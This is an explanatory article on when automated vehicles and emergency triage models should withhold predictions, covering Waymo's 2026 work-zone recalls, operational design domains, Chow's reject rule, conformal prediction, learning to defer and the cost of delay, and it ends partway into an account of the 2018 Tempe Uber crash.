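# When automated vehicles and emergency triage systems should withhold a prediction, and how the limits are set

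## What it means for a car or a triage system to withhold a prediction

A system abstains when it declines to give a prediction or decision on a case it could have answered. Engineers care about abstention because machine-learning models give approximate answers, and some of those answers are wrong without looking wrong. In a spam filter, abstaining does little harm, since the message waits until somebody reads it. Abstention is harder to handle in automated vehicles and emergency triage (the ranking of patients by urgency on arrival), because a car on a freeway keeps moving and a patient in a waiting room is still ill while the software gives no answer.

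Suppose a driverless car approaches a row of cones at night, and its software cannot determine whether they close the car's lane or the one beside it. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 29 metres every second. If the part of the software that labels lanes gives no label, the car keeps its speed and steering until another part changes them. Withholding the label therefore means driving on into a lane that may have workers in it, unless an engineer has programmed the car to brake when the label is missing.

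Suppose a man of 55 walks into an emergency department with chest pain. A model uses his age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint to estimate the chance that he will need intensive care. The estimate falls in a range that the model's designers did not trust, so the system does not show it. He stays in the queue, where either a nurse ranks him without the model or, in a department that sorts patients by the score, he keeps his place by time of arrival. Meanwhile, whatever is causing the pain continues. Such a case is ordinary. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) analysed 135,470 adult visits to US emergency departments. Only 2.1 per cent ended in direct admission to intensive care or death in hospital, and among those visits nonspecific chest pain tied with pneumonia as the most common diagnosis.

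Cases similar to the car with the cones have occurred on real roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo described six events in April 2026 in which its cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* recalled his car speeding up with construction signs and police lights in view. None of these cars abstained, and a rule for abstaining works only if the system detects a reason to abstain. Waymo traced the failures to software that did not recognise the work zone or that gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

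### Three levels of holding back

The smallest unit that can withhold a prediction is a single component, such as a lane classifier that returns no label or a triage model that returns no score. Suppression, which means hiding a model's prediction from the clinician because it is probably wrong, also counts as withholding at this level.

The whole system can also refrain from taking any new action. The car then starts no new manoeuvre, and the triage software neither ranks the patient nor raises an alert.

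The operator, rather than the car, can also withdraw the service, as Waymo did several times in 2026. It restricted freeway driving after the April events and again after those of 18 May, and began to resume it on 25 June with new software. In November it halted freeway trips across the United States after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rides on city streets continued as normal, Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

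An abstention at one level leaves a decision for the next. When the classifier gives no label, the planning software still has to control the wheels and brakes, and without a rule for missing labels it will treat the lane as open. If it has a rule that stops the car, the drivers behind, a remote worker, and perhaps a recovery crew have to act. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many robotaxis needed that kind of help at the same time. If the company then withdraws the service, no new trips start on the freeway, but the cars already there still need a way off it.

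A hospital needs fewer fallback steps than a driverless car, which has no driver in the seat to take over. If an emergency department switches off its triage model, its nurses go back to doing triage as they did before the model was installed.

### What happens in place of an answer

Fallback is the general term for what a system does after it abstains. The four main kinds are continuing with a cautious default, stopping, handing over to a human, and gathering more evidence.

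The usual cautious default on the road is to slow down. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a car facing something novel "hedge its bets" by slowing and leaving more room around the unknown object. Waymo's remedy for the work-zone problem likewise reduces speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. But two months earlier, in May, the company had filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that was possibly impassable. One of them had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Slowing down gives a car more time to detect a worker and makes any collision less severe, but a car that slows without stopping can still enter deep water. Whether a default is cautious therefore depends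 on the hazard, which is often what the software could not identify.

When a vehicle withholds a prediction, stopping seems the natural fallback, although a stopped car obstructs the traffic behind it. Triage has no real equivalent because an emergency department cannot stop its queue, and a patient left unranked is in practice treated as low priority.

Researchers use the term deferral for abstention that passes a case to a human or to another system. Some cars defer by asking the person in the driver's seat to take control. Robotaxis defer through remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the vehicle while it continues to drive itself. Waymo's July remedy allows more remote assistance when a car has entered a freeway work zone. In medicine, the system defers to the triage nurse.

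Gathering more evidence takes time. A car can creep forward until a parked lorry no longer blocks its view of the cones. A nurse can repeat a blood-pressure reading or take an electrocardiogram. This is often the best choice when there are a few minutes to spare, but it doesn't help a car that has only two seconds.

The human who receives a deferred case also makes mistakes. US emergency departments mostly triage with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels: immediate (1), emergent (2), urgent (3), semi-urgent (4) and non-urgent (5). Under-triage is ranking a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and over-triage is ranking them as more urgent. Raita and colleagues' test data indicate roughly how common both are. Of the 823 patients who went on to intensive care or died, about half (414) had been placed at levels 3 to 5, where patients wait longer. Of the 5,814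 patients at levels 1 and 2, only 409 had either outcome. This measure overstates over-triage, because it includes patients whom prompt treatment kept out of intensive care.

The best-scoring model in the same study, a deep neural network, caught 657 of the 823 critical patients and flagged 10,298 patients in total. It caught 248 more critical patients than levels 1 and 2 of the index did, but flagged 4,484 more patients. The model dates from 2019 and used survey records, so these results don't describe any current product. In this comparison, withholding the model's predictions and relying on the index would mean fewer patients flagged but more critical patients missed. Withholding a prediction helps a patient only where the model's errors would have done more harm than those of the nurse who takes over.

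### Where a system may operate, and when it may decline to act

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers cite as J3016, defines the shared vocabulary for vehicles and grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for abstention. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system drives within its set conditions and needs no such person.

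Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designed the vehicle for. Part of an ODD can be drawn on a map. Waymo has such a map for Northern California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an enlarged area on 21 November 2025. A domain can also shrink, as it did when the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways a year later.

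The medical counterpart is intended use, meaning the patients, setting, inputs and purpose that a manufacturer specifies for a device. The data used to build a model suggest where such limits might fall. Raita and colleagues studied only adults and dropped 67,674 of 209,800 recorded visits because information was missing. A device built on the remaining visits would be untested on children and largely untested on patients who arrive without a full set of readings.

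When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. At level 4 the automated system has to get there without help. At level 3 that duty can fall to the human. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), a glossary entry based on J3016, explains that this is because driving and falling back are separate functions, and a system may be capable of one without the other. A level 3 car might be able to pull over by itself when there is a free shoulder alongside, but it is still not level 4 if it cannot do so when there is none.

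The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal that splits the term "minimal risk condition" in two to settle whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as one. The *attainable* condition is the best state the car can reach given all its present faults. The *expected* condition is the state that a working automated driver ought to reach with this vehicle on this road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both definitions. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do. But the automated system has failed to reach the expected condition, because a working one could have done better with the same vehicle and road.

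A good argument for the proposal is that if a minimal risk condition were any stop a car can manage, every car that reliably stops in its lane would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would cease to exist. The drawback is that someone has to decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the automated driver or to the rest of the car, and that boundary is hard to draw.

The official wording is also still changing. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) reproduces a 2019 definition that required only a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a May 2026 amendment to the draft United Nations rules on automated driving replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a more modest and probably more accurate phrase.

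The operating domain determines where a system may operate, but not the states in which it may safely decline to act. The maker fixes the domain in advance, in terms such as road type and weather. The safe states change from second to second with the car's speed and lane, the traffic behind it, whether there is a shoulder, and the condition of its sensors.

Whether a car is inside its domain does not determine whether it can safely refuse to act. A robotaxi at the kerb before a trip is inside its domain and can decline to set off without risk. The same car in the middle lane of an approved freeway is also inside its domain, but refusing to act there is dangerous. A car parked in a blizzard is outside its domain and safe where it stands. A car that has left its domain at speed, for example by entering a closed work zone, is in danger because its predictions are least trustworthy when it most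 needs them.

In triage, too, the effect of withholding a score depends on the department's workload, even when the patient falls squarely within the model's intended use. With the same patient and model, a missing score causes a delay of about a minute if a nurse is free at the desk, but may cause a delay of an hour if forty people are waiting and the list is sorted by score. A statement of intended use that describes only patients and inputs leaves out the department's workload.

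### The engineers' terms, and the dispute

Engineers usually use other terms for "predictive restraint". Researchers who work on classifiers call it the reject option. The classic version is Chow's rule, which rejects a case when the expected loss from answering it is greater than the expected loss from rejecting it. They also use the term selective prediction for answering only the cases a model is confident about, and coverage for the share of cases answered. Vehicle engineers speak of operating domains, which now have published standards, and device makers speak of intended use. Using selective prediction assumes that there is an acceptable way to handle rejected cases, and defining an operating domain assumes that someone can list the relevant conditions beforehand.

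There are three views about what a safety-critical system should do at the limits of its competence. The first is that it should abstain when it is uncertain. The second is that it should always have an action ready, because withholding a prediction also has effects on a road or in a waiting room. The third is that people should set the limits of operation in advance and keep the system within them. The views differ on four questions: whether a system can detect that it has left its domain, whether stopping is safe, whether human help arrives in time, and how care is affected when a triage model gives no prediction.

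## The case for abstaining when uncertain

People act on a wrong answer that looks right, but they check for themselves when there is no answer. For example, a patient goes home if a model confidently labels a malignant tumour benign, but a radiologist examines the scan if the model gives no label. Rabanser (2025) uses this example in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, along with that of a car in dense fog. The fog degrades the camera images, and Rabanser argues that the car should slow down or stop safely rather than act on an overconfident reading of them.

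Patients expect a human expert to withhold judgment when uncertain. A doctor with contradictory test results may put off a diagnosis and order another test, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in their survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*.

Abstaining can also make a mediocre model useful. A model that is often wrong may still be reliable on some cases, and a rule for abstaining lets a hospital use it on those and leave the rest to staff. Without such a rule, a nurse who receives fifty scores has to either trust or check all of them. If the system withholds the ten least certain scores, she knows which patients need a closer look.

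### Chow's rule

In 1957, Chow published the standard rule for deciding when a model is too uncertain to answer, and returned to it in 1970. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and d, a value between 0 and 1, for an abstention. For each case, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and p_max is the largest of these probabilities.

If the system answers, it should give the likeliest answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − p_max. The expected cost of answering is therefore 1 − p_max. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. So the system should abstain when d is smaller than 1 − p_max, which is the same as:

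abstain when p_max < 1 − d

Let d be the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. If d is 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80 per cent sure. As d approaches 0, it abstains on nearly everything.

The abstention penalty d also has an upper limit, which Schuster (2025) explains in *Abstaining machine learning* by comparison with guessing. With m possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/m, so the expected loss from choosing it is at most (m − 1)/m. If d is higher than that, the system never abstains. The limit is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and 0.8 for a choice among five triage levels.

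Following the rule in each case also gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses the same probabilities, because the total loss is the sum of the losses in the separate cases, so minimizing each one minimizes the total. This holds only if the probabilities are correct and the decision about one patient doesn't change the loss from the decision about the next.

### A triage example

Chow's simplest version treats all errors alike, which no emergency department would do. Suppose instead that missing a critical patient carries a penalty of 50, a false alarm 1, and human review 0.1. If p is the probability that the patient is critical, the expected penalty is 50p for leaving the patient in the ordinary queue, 1 − p for flagging the patient as critical, and 0.1 for review.

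| Chance that the patient is critical | Ordinary queue (50p) | Flag as critical (1 − p) | Human review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.1 | Ordinary queue |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.1 | Review |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 | Review |
| 95% | 47.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Flag |

Review has a lower expected loss than the ordinary queue when 0.1 is less than 50p, which means p is above 0.2 per cent. It has a lower expected loss than flagging when 0.1 is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 90 per cent. Between those two values, the system should abstain and pass the patient to a human.

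That band is very wide. A patient at the average risk in Raita and colleagues' data, 2.1 per cent, falls well inside it. The model may clear a patient by itself only if it estimates the chance of a critical outcome at below one in 500, so it will hand most patients over unless it separates high-risk from low-risk patients very sharply.

The band of probabilities in which review is the best option narrows as the loss assigned to review rises. At a loss of 0.5 the band runs from 1 to 50 per cent, and at 0.9 it runs from 1.8 to 10 per cent. Above about 0.98 review is never the best option, because even at the worst value of p (one in 51) the better of the other two options has an expected loss of about 0.98.

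The example also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer misses one critical patient in ten, the expected loss from review is 0.1 + 5p, and the upper end of the band drops from 90 to 15 per cent. If the reviewer misses half of them, roughly as the Emergency Severity Index did in Raita and colleagues' test data, the expected loss is 0.1 + 25p, and review is the best choice only between 0.4 and 3.5 per cent. The system should then immediately flag a patient with a 50 per cent chance of being critical, because the expected loss is 0.5 from flagging and 12.6 from review. A nurse who knows that the model was unsure might do better than the index did. Still, the case for abstaining is much more sensitive to the reviewer's error rate than the simple calculation suggests.

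### Selective risk and coverage

Hospitals and carmakers rarely agree on what an error costs, so researchers often compare systems without using costs at all. They report coverage and selective risk, which is the average loss on the cases that the system answers. If g is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains:

coverage = average of g

selective risk = average of (loss × g) ÷ coverage

If a model makes wrong predictions for 100 of 1,000 patients, its selective risk at full coverage is 10 per cent. If it withholds the 300 predictions with the lowest confidence, and 80 of the 100 errors are among them, coverage falls to 70 per cent and selective risk falls to 20 errors in 700, or 2.9 per cent.

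Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. For a useful model, risk falls as coverage shrinks. If the model withheld predictions at random, the curve would be flat at 10 per cent. With a perfect ranking, it would withhold the 100 errors first and reach zero risk at 90 per cent coverage. An engineer can then set a tolerable risk and find the highest coverage that meets it, or set the coverage and find the lowest risk.

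Real models fall short of the perfect curve. Rabanser divides the shortfall into five parts: randomness in the outcomes, the limits of the model, mistakes in ranking cases by confidence, chance variation in small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. More data or a larger model reduces some of these, but no model can remove the randomness in which patients deteriorate.

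Selective risk leaves out the cases on which the system abstained, and a driver-monitoring study shows how much that can matter. In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify the demand on a driver as low or high from cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance. A second component, the gate, either accepted the classification or abstained and triggered a safety intervention.

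When the network answered every time, it labelled 17.4 per cent of the high-demand samples as low. With the gate, it answered about 84 per cent of all samples, and that error rate fell to 5.3 per cent. Abstaining at random on the same number of samples would have left the rate at 14.7 per cent, and a plain confidence threshold would have left it at 10.3 per cent, so the gate was better at finding the errors.

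But the gate also abstained on 12.7 per cent of the high-demand samples. Together with the remaining misses, that left 18.0 per cent without a correct label, slightly more than the 17.4 per cent at the start. The gate had mostly turned unnoticed misses into noticed ones, which helps only if the abstention leads to an intervention that works. The study did not test what drivers do after a warning.

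### Confidence thresholds

The simplest way to build an abstaining system is to add a confidence cut-off to an ordinary classifier. Engineers train the model as usual and treat the probability it gives its top answer as its confidence. They then choose the cut-off by running the model on cases held out from training. If they want the system to answer 80 per cent of cases, they set the cut-off so that 20 per cent of the held-out cases fall below it. In use, the system answers when its confidence is above the cut-off and abstains otherwise.

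This procedure keeps coverage close to the target as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. It gives no guarantee for any single patient, and it does not withhold a wrong prediction made with high confidence.

The cut-off of 1 − d in Chow's rule makes sense only if the model is calibrated. For example, 80 per cent of the cases that a calibrated model gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out as predicted. Neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers can correct this after training by rescaling the probabilities on held-out data, but Rabanser shows that rescaling cannot improve the choice of which predictions to withhold if it preserves the order of the confidence scores, because the same patients stay at the bottom of the list.

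Good average calibration can also hide a problem with rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence scores for medical models that handle images and text, cites a finding by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues that when calibration errors differ between conditions, abstention harms the under-represented ones, even if the overall error is small. For example, a model that is overconfident about ruling out a rare disease will keep answering for the patients on whom it should abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites work by Machcha and colleagues on medical language models, which found that skill at diagnosis does not bring skill at abstaining. Separately, confidence scores can fail altogether on inputs unlike the training data.

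A confidence score can draw on more than the top probability. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed for emergency triage, where records are often incomplete. The model makes one prediction from structured data such as vital signs and another from the written triage note. It rates the structured data by how many of the important fields staff have filled in, and the note by its length and how decisive the resulting prediction is. It combines these ratings with the disagreement between the two predictions and the gap in probability between the two most likely urgency levels to produce a score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the system defers the patient for further assessment.

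Training penalises under-triage more heavily than over-triage, so the model tends to rank patients as more urgent. Qiang and colleagues report a better trade-off between risk and coverage on MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits. The results come from past records, so no patient had to wait for someone to review a deferred case.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate. A hospital might choose 90 per cent, for example. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

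1. Engineers set aside patients with known outcomes whom the model has not seen in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each patient they compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. They rank the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every outcome whose score would be 0.7 or less, which here means every outcome with a probability of at least 30 per cent.

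If a patient has an 85 per cent chance of being stable, the system's prediction set contains only "stable". If the chance is 60 per cent, the set contains both "stable" and "critical", and the system treats this as an abstention.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is drawn in the same way as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90 per cent. Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability: shuffling the old and new patients would make no statistical difference. (They also call the 90 per cent "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases answered.)

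The guarantee applies to the average over all patients, not to those who get a single answer. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports prediction sets, built from electrical recordings of the uterus, that contained the true outcome close to 90 per cent of the time, as intended. But 72.7 per cent of the sets contained both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the misses, roughly 10 per cent of cases, must therefore lie among the 27.3 per cent that gave a single answer. This means that more than a third of the single answers were wrong, and a clinician who assumed each was 90 per cent reliable would be badly misled.

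Exchangeability often fails when a model is used on a new group of patients. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) tested four conformal procedures on pancreatic cancer, aiming to include the true subtype 95 per cent of the time in a different cohort. The best procedure reached only 85.3 per cent and didn't abstain on any patient, so there was no sign that its guarantee no longer held.

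The sets can also be too large. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets from three conformal methods with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes.

A related approach limits how often a system makes one particular harmful error. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applied it to intensive-care alarms, where the harmful error is silencing a genuine alarm. The 5 per cent limit held in most of the development tests and in every run on the official test split, and the system silenced 1.5 per cent of genuine alarms. The statistical correction grows with the number of candidate policies that engineers try, so trying enough to find a good policy may make it impossible to certify any. Choosing the candidates on separate data raised the number of certified tests from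 1 in 15 to 8 in 15. The study is probably the most convincing evidence so far for abstaining in medicine, because the limit applies to the error that matters to the patient.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes into account whether the human would do better than the model, which a system that abstains only because it is unsure ignores. Engineers collect cases for which they have the correct answer, the model's answer and the expert's answer. They use these cases to train a selection function that estimates whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right on a new case. The system defers when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting the expert.

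Chow's fixed d thus becomes a figure that varies from case to case. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and asking a nurse carries a penalty of 0.05. If the model's confidence is 70 per cent and nurses get such cases right 60 per cent of the time, the system should answer. If the model's confidence is 90 per cent and nurses are right 99 per cent of the time, it should defer, because the expected penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that a threshold on this kind of comparison is optimal. However, the method assumes that the expert's past record is a fair guide to future cases, and that the expert will behave the same way once the system is running.

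An early medical study shows what the method can gain and what it tends to leave out. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained fifty neural networks for each diagnosis, identical in design but with different random starting points. A further network received the fifty probabilities along with two measures of uncertainty, and either gave a diagnosis or deferred the patient. The team compared it with learning to defer without the uncertainty measures, at equal F1 scores. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity in a single figure, with 1 as the best.)

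| Diagnosis | Data | F1 with no deferral | F1 on patients kept | Deferred without uncertainty measures | Deferred with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Discharge summaries | 0.74 | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any comorbidity | Structured records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lung | Chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung | Chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

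The uncertainty measures reduced human work on every task, most of all for fluid around the lung. They also made the system easier to tune, because accuracy rose steadily as the system deferred more patients. Without the measures, accuracy did not always rise steadily.

A cruder method, which deferred patients whenever the fifty networks disagreed, failed on the X-rays. All fifty agreed on the diagnosis for every image, including the ones they got wrong, so the method deferred no one. Disagreement between networks therefore cannot be relied on to reveal errors.

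To achieve this improvement, the system deferred between a third and a half of the patients. It had to defer 70 per cent or more to reach about 99 per cent accuracy on fluid around the lung. Liu and colleagues included no clinicians in the study. They gave every deferral the same penalty, and their overall score assumed that every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. The study used discharge summaries, which hospital staff write at the end of a stay, when nobody is waiting for the result. It therefore tested how well a system picks cases to hand over, but not what happens to those cases afterwards.

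Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption that abstaining leaves the expert's judgement unchanged. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more cases when told that a system had withheld its prediction than when they had no system. Only clinicians new to AI were affected, though they may also have differed in other ways from those with experience of it. An expert's record from before the system was introduced may therefore overstate how well that expert will handle deferred cases.

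### Abstention and suspended judgement

Philosophers call declining to answer "suspension of judgement", a neutral stance on a question that is neither belief nor disbelief. Schuster asks how closely machine abstention matches it, starting with the reasons for each.

A person can suspend judgement because the evidence favours no answer, which Schuster, following earlier work, calls a privative justification. Similarly, in ambiguity abstention, a classifier declines to predict because a patient's readings fit two classes about equally well. A person can also have a positive reason to stay neutral, such as knowing that chance decides whether a ticket wins a fair lottery. Schuster compares this to outlier abstention, where an input unlike anything in the training data is itself a reason to decline, before anyone considers the possible answers.

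Schuster then describes two ways engineers build in abstention. In an attached system, the classifier picks an answer, and a separate component then checks whether its confidence in that answer is high enough, as with the thresholds above. She concludes that this is not really suspension, because the check responds to a different question from the one under discussion. In a merged system, abstention is one of the outputs the classifier learns to choose. During training, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and something in between, such as 0.2, for abstaining. Such a system responds to the original question by declining all the set answers, which is much closer to what a person does.

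Schuster prefers merged systems, partly because they can better explain why they abstained. She describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels on a tenth of their training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed the smudge as the cause. An attached system can usually report only that its confidence was too low. The fuller explanation could be useful in triage, since a nurse who learns that a doubtful oxygen reading caused the abstention can retake the reading.

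A merged system's penalty for abstaining is set during training, so engineers have to retrain the model to change it. With an attached system, they can just move the threshold. This is a strong reason for an emergency department whose workload changes by the hour to choose an attached system, even though Schuster ranks that design lower.

For cars, the comparison with human judgement is also limited because suspending judgement on a question leaves open what to do in the meantime. A doctor who suspends judgement on whether a patient is having a heart attack must still decide whether to order an electrocardiogram. Schuster restricts her argument to classifiers and sets aside robotics, where systems act physically, as a car does.

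### The price of abstaining

The case for abstaining rests on the assumption that abstention carries a fixed, low penalty. This penalty is the constant d in Chow's rule and the 0.1 for review in the triage example. Liu and colleagues made it a constant because they lacked data on their experts. In the training formula that Qiang and colleagues use, deferring a patient carries no penalty until the model's average confidence drops below a target. Ruggieri and Pugnana acknowledge that setting the penalty is not straightforward and depends heavily on context.

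*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) argues that abstention is valuable when it comes with a fallback suited to the workflow. It cites a proposal by Yala and colleagues for screening mammograms, in which a model sorts the scans to reduce radiologists' workload. Any scan the model does not settle goes to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway, and a delay of some hours rarely matters to a woman without symptoms.

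The penalty for abstaining also depends on which fallback follows. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* separates asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician, while a single "abstain" output combines them. Repeating a reading takes far less staff time than a doctor's assessment, so a single value of d cannot describe both.

A fixed penalty for deferring also cannot describe harm that grows with delay, as when a patient is getting worse or a car is still moving. Even if every review takes the same time, the penalty changes once reviewers are busy. Suppose 30 patients arrive each hour, the model defers 20 of them, and the only reviewer needs four minutes for each. That is 80 minutes of work every hour, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes an hour. Each deferral now lengthens the wait for later patients, which breaks the condition that let Chow treat every case separately.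 If all 20 deferred patients arrive together, the penalty for the first may still be 0.1, but the twentieth waits 76 minutes for a review to begin.

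## The case for always having an action ready

Anyone who designs a car or a triage system to withhold predictions is also choosing what happens while it does so. The view that a system should always have an action ready implies that a component may abstain only if a tested fallback takes over before the delay does harm.

The requirement to always have an action ready applies to the whole system, so a lane classifier may still return no label if the planning software has an action for that case and the car has time to carry it out. When the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule grows with delay, the system should abstain on fewer cases, and sometimes on none.

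### Adding delay to the triage example

Take the triage example again, with its penalties of 50 for a missed critical patient, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for review. Suppose that waiting for the review also harms patients who really are critical, and let b be that harm on the same scale. With p again the chance that the patient is critical, the expected penalty for abstaining becomes:

0.1 + bp

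Review has a lower expected loss than the ordinary queue (50p) when p is above 0.1 ÷ (50 − b). It has a lower expected loss than flagging the patient as critical (1 − p) when p is below 0.9 ÷ (1 + b).

| Harm from waiting (b) | Review is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% and 90% |
| 10 | 0.25% and 8.2% |
| 30 | 0.5% and 2.9% |
| 45 | no value of p |

When b = 10, waiting for review does a critical patient one-fifth as much harm as a complete miss. This lowers the upper end of the review band from 90 to 8.2 per cent but barely changes the lower end, so the patients most likely to be critical are the first to leave the band as the harm from delay grows. For a patient with a 50 per cent chance of being critical, the expected penalty is now 5.1 for review and 0.5 for flagging.

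At b = 45 the abstention band disappears, and the best policy is to treat every patient whose estimated risk is above about 2 per cent (one in 51) as critical and leave the others in the queue.

A busy department can reach that point within an hour. Suppose the 20 deferred patients arrive together for a single reviewer, who spends four minutes on each, and waiting does a critical patient one unit of harm per minute. The twelfth patient waits 44 minutes, which leaves only a very narrow review band. The thirteenth waits 48 minutes, and the system should not have abstained for that patient.

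The reviewer's mistakes add to the harm from delay. If b = 10 and the reviewer misses one critical patient in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 15p, and the band shrinks to between 0.29 and 5.6 per cent.

The weak point of this argument is that it keeps the penalty for a false alarm at 1, however many patients the system flags. At a cut-off of 2 per cent, even a patient of average risk in Raita and colleagues' data would count as critical. Flagged patients need beds and doctors, and when those run out, they have to wait too. The 2 per cent rule is right for one patient in a department with room to spare, but it could make things worse in a crowded department.

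Estimating b is difficult, though researchers have worked on it for decades. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines a time-critical context as one where the expected value of an outcome falls as action is delayed, and mentions trauma care as an application. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), a paper by Horvitz and Rutledge that dates from 1991, describes how to quantify this loss. A decision maker judges the probability of death in an urgent case if treatment starts now and if it starts later. The difference is the loss from the delay, measured in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Their system, Protos, used this estimate to choose between recommending a treatment on a partial analysis and continuing to compute.

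*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) uses a more general form, u(A, H, t), the utility of taking action A after a delay t when the true state is H. Averaging over the possible states gives the expected utility of acting at each moment. If t makes no difference, the penalty for waiting is constant, as in Chow's rule. The numbers still come from expert judgement, and a single b for all patients is a crude average because a few minutes matter far more in a cardiac arrest than in most other emergencies.

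### One second at 15 metres per second

In the driving case, a car's braking distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is its speed and a is its constant rate of deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with braking at 6 m/s², that is 225 ÷ 12, or 18.75 metres.

Suppose there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, and the software takes one second to determine whether it is real. The car covers 15 metres in that second, leaving 15 metres to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2 × 6 × 15), or about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

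| Delay before braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | no impact |
| 0.75 s | 18.75 m | no impact |
| 0.8 s | 18 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 15 m | 6.7 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 11.6 m/s |
| 2 s | 0 m | 15 m/s |

The car can wait three-quarters of a second and still stop safely, but if it waits another quarter of a second, it collides at 24 km/h. Neither Chow's constant penalty for abstaining nor a penalty that grows steadily with each second fits this pattern, because abstaining is harmless until a deadline and quickly becomes dangerous after it.

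The car can also brake lightly while the classification is still uncertain. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for that second, it covers 14 metres and slows to 13 m/s. Full braking then stops it in another 14.1 metres, about 1.9 metres short of the obstacle. The classifier takes just as long, but the car stops in time because the planner has an action to take in the meantime.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a system that detected her in good time but took almost no action.

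The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or moving along the next lane.

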